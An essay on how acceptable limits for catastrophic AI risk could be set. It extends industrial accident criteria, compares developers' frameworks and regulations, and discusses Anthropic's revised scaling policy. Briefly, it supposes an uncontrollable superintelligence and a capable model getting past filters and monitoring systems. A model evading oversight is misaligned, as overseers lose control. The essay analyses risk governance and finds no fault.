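HSE's limit for an industrial accident with 50 or more deaths is once in 5,000 years. HSE did not intend it for human extinction, but extending it shows what an ordinary criterion would demand. If the permitted frequency F falls in proportion to the number of deaths N, then

F = k/N, where k = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01

For eight billion deaths, F is 0.01 divided by eight billion, or about one in a trillion a year. The Dutch limit for hazardous plants is far lower, because it falls with the square of the number of deaths.

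| Deaths in one accident | HSE's limit, extended | Dutch limit, extended |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Once in 5,000 years | Once in 2.5 million years |
| 5,000 | Once in 500,000 years | Once in 25 billion years |
| 1 million | Once in 100 million years | Once in a quadrillion years |
| 8 billion | Once in 800 billion years | Once in 64 sextillion years |

Nobody could test whether an AI system meets either limit in the bottom row. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets HSE's limit would take 2.4 trillion years without an extinction, and the universe is about 14 billion years old. A calculation couldn't show it either. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the analyst has made a mistake and the true risk is one in 1,000 a year, that chance adds one in a billion to the yearly risk, which is 800 times HSE's limit.

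A government couldn't simply adopt the figure. The two regulators' limits differ by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths and by a factor of 80 billion at eight billion deaths, so the result depends almost entirely on how steeply the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. The regulators chose that slope with industrial accidents in mind. HSE's limit also applies to a single site, and nobody has decided whether the equivalent for AI would be a model, a company or the whole industry. The limit also counts only people alive now, although extinction would prevent all future generations.

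HSE's limits on individual risk are far more permissive than the extended societal limit. If an accident would kill everybody, each person's yearly risk of dying in it equals its yearly probability. An extinction risk of one in a million a year would then be "broadly acceptable", although it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. That probability is 800,000 times what the extended societal limit allows.

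Some forecasts of AI risk exceed even HSE's upper limit for individual risk, which is one in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points due to AI. Spread evenly over the period, the AI share is a risk of about one in 2,500 a year.

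### Whether any risk is low enough

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people can make advanced AI safer but never "100% safe", and that anything less is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. He accepts that people can fully control some AI, such as a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses, but his argument is about the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. He thinks people may get several attempts at controlling simpler systems but would get only one at controlling a superintelligent one.

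The argument is strongest for a system that will run indefinitely. If the risk of a catastrophe is a constant 1% a year, the chance of one within a century is 63%. If the risk is one in 10,000 a year, the chance is 1% over a century and 63% over 10,000 years. A constant risk that looks small to one generation will therefore almost certainly lead to a catastrophe eventually.

But the risk doesn't have to stay constant. If it started at 1% and people learned to halve it every year, the total would never exceed 2%. A rule that rejects every course of action with some chance of extinction would also reject not building advanced AI, because asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war would still be possible. Whether building it is acceptable therefore depends on how large the risk is, and the impossibility of perfect safety doesn't settle that.

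Yampolskiy also quotes an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky still puts the chance of disaster above 95%. Yampolskiy's answer is about the burden of proof. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and he finds no proof or rigorous argument that people can control a superintelligence. That is a good reason for caution about building one, but it doesn't prove that building one would be dangerous.

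A narrower version of his position forbids particular outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigns for clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that everyone should find unacceptable. Like the Delaney clause, such a red line covers one hazard completely and leaves the rest to other rules.

### Limits stated as numbers

Other researchers would set a limit above zero and state it as a risk threshold, a probability and severity of harm above which the developer must act. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it names that level. It might, for example, accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon. A company that names its limit only after estimating the risk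 can easily persuade itself that the estimate is low enough. Setting the limit in advance makes this harder and also lets the company compare safeguards against different dangers.

Koessler and colleagues also give the main objections. Estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must keep its risk estimate below a limit has an incentive to produce a low one. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost, and how to handle uncertainty. In their example of a threshold, the chance of criminals using a model to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but they don't specify X or Y.

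Russell proposes a numerical limit in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). He reasons that if people accept a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable yearly chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. His limit is still 800 to 8,000 times as high as HSE's extended one. The multiple is also very rough, because the article's estimates of catastrophic harm, between 10% and 25% from three AI executives, have no stated period, whereas his limit is for a single year.

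Experts disagree about the size of the risk even more than about the limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from less than 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Yampolskiy. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a mean estimate of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. Some estimates are for extinction and others for a permanent loss of human power, so they are not all comparable, and they cannot be checked against an accident record. Russell's limit would probably amount to a ban under almost any of these estimates. Even a 0.01% risk spread over a century is one in a million a year, a hundred times the higher of his two figures.

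A government could also cap the risk at a much higher level. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes some of its figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, 18 months of development at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the probability falls to about 40%. These figures are judgements within a scenario, not measurements, but they illustrate how caps could work as planned and still leave a risk that no aviation or nuclear regulator would accept.

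Because risk estimates are so poor, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds indirectly for now. The developer decides how much risk is too much, works out which abilities would push a model past that level, and then tests for them.

### Limits stated as abilities

Most developers start with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to adding safeguards. The great advantage of these thresholds is that testers can check whether a model completes a task. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable, which they could define by ability or by risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by METR in which nine of 12 published policies had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

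An ability is only an indirect sign of risk, because the harm also depends on who can use the model and what they could do without it. Anterola and colleagues connect the two with a formula for cyberattacks:

added harm = (attempts × success rate × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product, without AI)

Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the expected harm rises to $1.2 billion, so the model adds $700 million. If the developer releases it only to vetted customers, and this prevents 90% of the increase, the model adds $70 million. The same model could therefore exceed a limit on added harm if released publicly but stay within it if released only to vetted customers.

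Anterola and colleagues put the global cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, a developer that wanted a highly capable model to add less than $1 billion a year to that cost would have to limit the model's exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They say most of these assumptions are illustrative choices of their own, so the 1.5% figure is something for auditors to investigate rather than a finding.

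Developers also set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks applies when a model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or can automatically find and exploit useful vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold.

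Anterola and colleagues propose a simulated 32-step attack on a company network as a common minimum test. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed the whole attack within a fixed computing budget. No model tested up to February 2026 did so. In tests of two models from April 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. The rule also requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that a lucky result doesn't trigger it. This adds no protection, because a single success always meets the requirement with the chosen method. The test is still more useful than a phrase like "severe scale", because two auditors who ran it would probably agree on the result.

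For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a minimum. Anthropic (2026) reports similar difficulties with its own thresholds. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that their risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they take so long that a more powerful model is available before they finish.

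Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up research leaves similar room for judgement. The February policy set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In November 2026 the company wrote in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

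### Comparing a model with what already exists

A developer can also consider a model's marginal risk, which is how much the model adds to an existing risk. This makes sense in simple cases. If a criminal can already get the same instructions from another model, a refusal protects nobody and makes the new model less useful to everyone else. The French railways' GAME rule uses this kind of comparison.

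The railways compare new trains with a fairly stable baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an April review of the literature, found that AI developers use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Some of these change with every release. If each new model carries 10% more risk than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times its original level.

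Comparing a model with its competitors can also hide a risk that companies create together. Suppose two companies each plan to release a model that would help terrorists make a pathogen. Each can correctly say that its own release adds almost no risk because the other model will be available anyway, yet together they create the whole danger. A limit on marginal risk would allow both releases, whereas a limit on total risk would block at least one and give the companies a reason to agree to release neither.

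### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

Anthropic used to have a limit that did not depend on what its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic won't commit to meeting the industry standard alone.

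The main reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

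Anthropic gave three further reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since RAND had judged that nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model.

Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay will last until Anthropic can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and that its own safeguards are worse. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, both Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve. Anthropic had revised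 the policy three more times by the end of May.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. The competitive argument has a serious weakness because every developer can use it. If they all do, nobody pauses, even if they would all prefer a general pause. Anthropic also judges for itself how close its competitors are. In Anthropic's defence, a promise that a company expects to break protects nobody, and admitting this early gives governments more time to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI also both stopped some training after the agent incidents of 2026, so competition doesn't rule out every pause.

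### What developers' frameworks commit them to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A developer got 0% for a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers split the initial scoring by criterion, and two more checked the results for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

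Only Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) scored above 10% for setting a risk tolerance. Several developers described the harm they wanted to prevent, but no developer combined the severity of a harm with its probability. None explained how it had chosen its tolerance, and they scored almost nothing for seeking outside or public advice on it. None set a substantial measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking more than 99% of attempts to bypass them.

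Stelling and colleagues scored the developers' written frameworks, and the developers' actual practice may be better or worse. They gave credit for having a process, regardless of its quality. They also work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they assessed. These limitations make the ranking uncertain but hardly affect the finding on probabilities, which readers can check in the frameworks.

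A company can say what it would tolerate even if it can't measure whether it has stayed within that limit, and readers could then see if it later relaxed the limit. This answers developers who might object that these criteria come from industries with decades of accident data, and that any number they chose would be invented. Stelling and colleagues do agree that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

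Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies usually judge each danger separately and rarely explain how they add them up. A model that falls just within its limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and sabotage may still be too dangerous overall. The risks are hard to add up because some are measured in dollars, some in deaths and some, such as discrimination, in neither. The review found that developers often leave out the safety margins that regulators ask for. These margins should allow for weak tests and for safeguards that people manage to switch off.

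### Rules in Europe, California and Washington

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, which it identifies partly by a threshold of 10^25 operations in training. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, apply criteria for acceptable risk and include a safety margin. They can express a risk as a score such as "moderate", or as a probability range combined with a damage range. Ziosi and colleagues quote the Code's example of the second format, which is "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage", so developers must set a limit but can choose the numbers themselves.

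California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Under the law, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act uses similar figures. California's casualty threshold is almost the same as the one HSE set for industrial accidents, but HSE also specified a frequency, which California does not.

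| Source of the limit | How bad | How often |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, for industrial sites | 50 or more deaths | At most once in 5,000 years |
| Aviation regulators | Catastrophic failure of an aircraft | At most about once in a billion flight hours for each cause |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer decides | The developer decides |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No figure |
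| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figure |
| xAI's framework, for misuse | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | No figure |

California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. Anterola and colleagues note that it can't penalise them for falling below a common minimum, because none exists. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise of a 1% failure rate.

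The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these three steps is itself a limit on risk. Auditors could check whether a company follows its own rules, but without a limit they would have no agreed basis for saying that the remaining risk is too high.

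### Who should set the limit

Khlaaf and West think developers should not set the limits. A developer profits from a loose limit while other people bear most of the risk, and voters can't remove its managers. Khlaaf and West write that in the United States, elected representatives, regulators and experts together settled the limits for older dangerous technologies. Starr, for example, proposed risk levels for nuclear power but left the decision to society. His upper bound was about one death a year per 10,000 people, and his design target was about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards.

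Khlaaf and West add that all this happened during the Cold War. Americans feared falling behind the Soviet Union at least as much as AI companies now fear falling behind each other or China, yet the country still developed strict limits for nuclear power. This is good evidence against the claim that competition makes limits impossible. It is weaker against Anthropic's argument, because a public limit would bind all American developers at once, whereas Anthropic was deciding what to promise on its own.

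Many of the people Khlaaf and West criticise agree with them about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Russell wants governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence. Even Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. They disagree about what developers should do until such arrangements exist. Developers make decisions about risk with every release, and a published threshold at least lets outsiders criticise those decisions. Khlaaf and West worry that such thresholds will become permanent by default. They have some reason to worry, because SB 53 enforces whatever a developer has written.

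Democratic deliberation also has limits. Legislatures move slowly, while developers replace their models every few months and hold much of the evidence. Voters in one country can't consent on behalf of people elsewhere, which matters more for a risk of extinction than for the risk from a nuclear plant. Even a parliament that set a limit of one in a billion through a legitimate process would have no way to tell whether a model met it.

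A public body could set some limits without estimating a probability. Aviation regulators, for example, ban designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. An equivalent rule for AI might forbid a developer to rely on a single filter, employee or monitoring system to prevent mass deaths. An inspector could check compliance by examining the design. Safeguards can still fail together, and a sufficiently capable model might get past several of them, so the rule wouldn't make the risk acceptable by itself. But a legislature could adopt it without first settling whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% or 99.9%.
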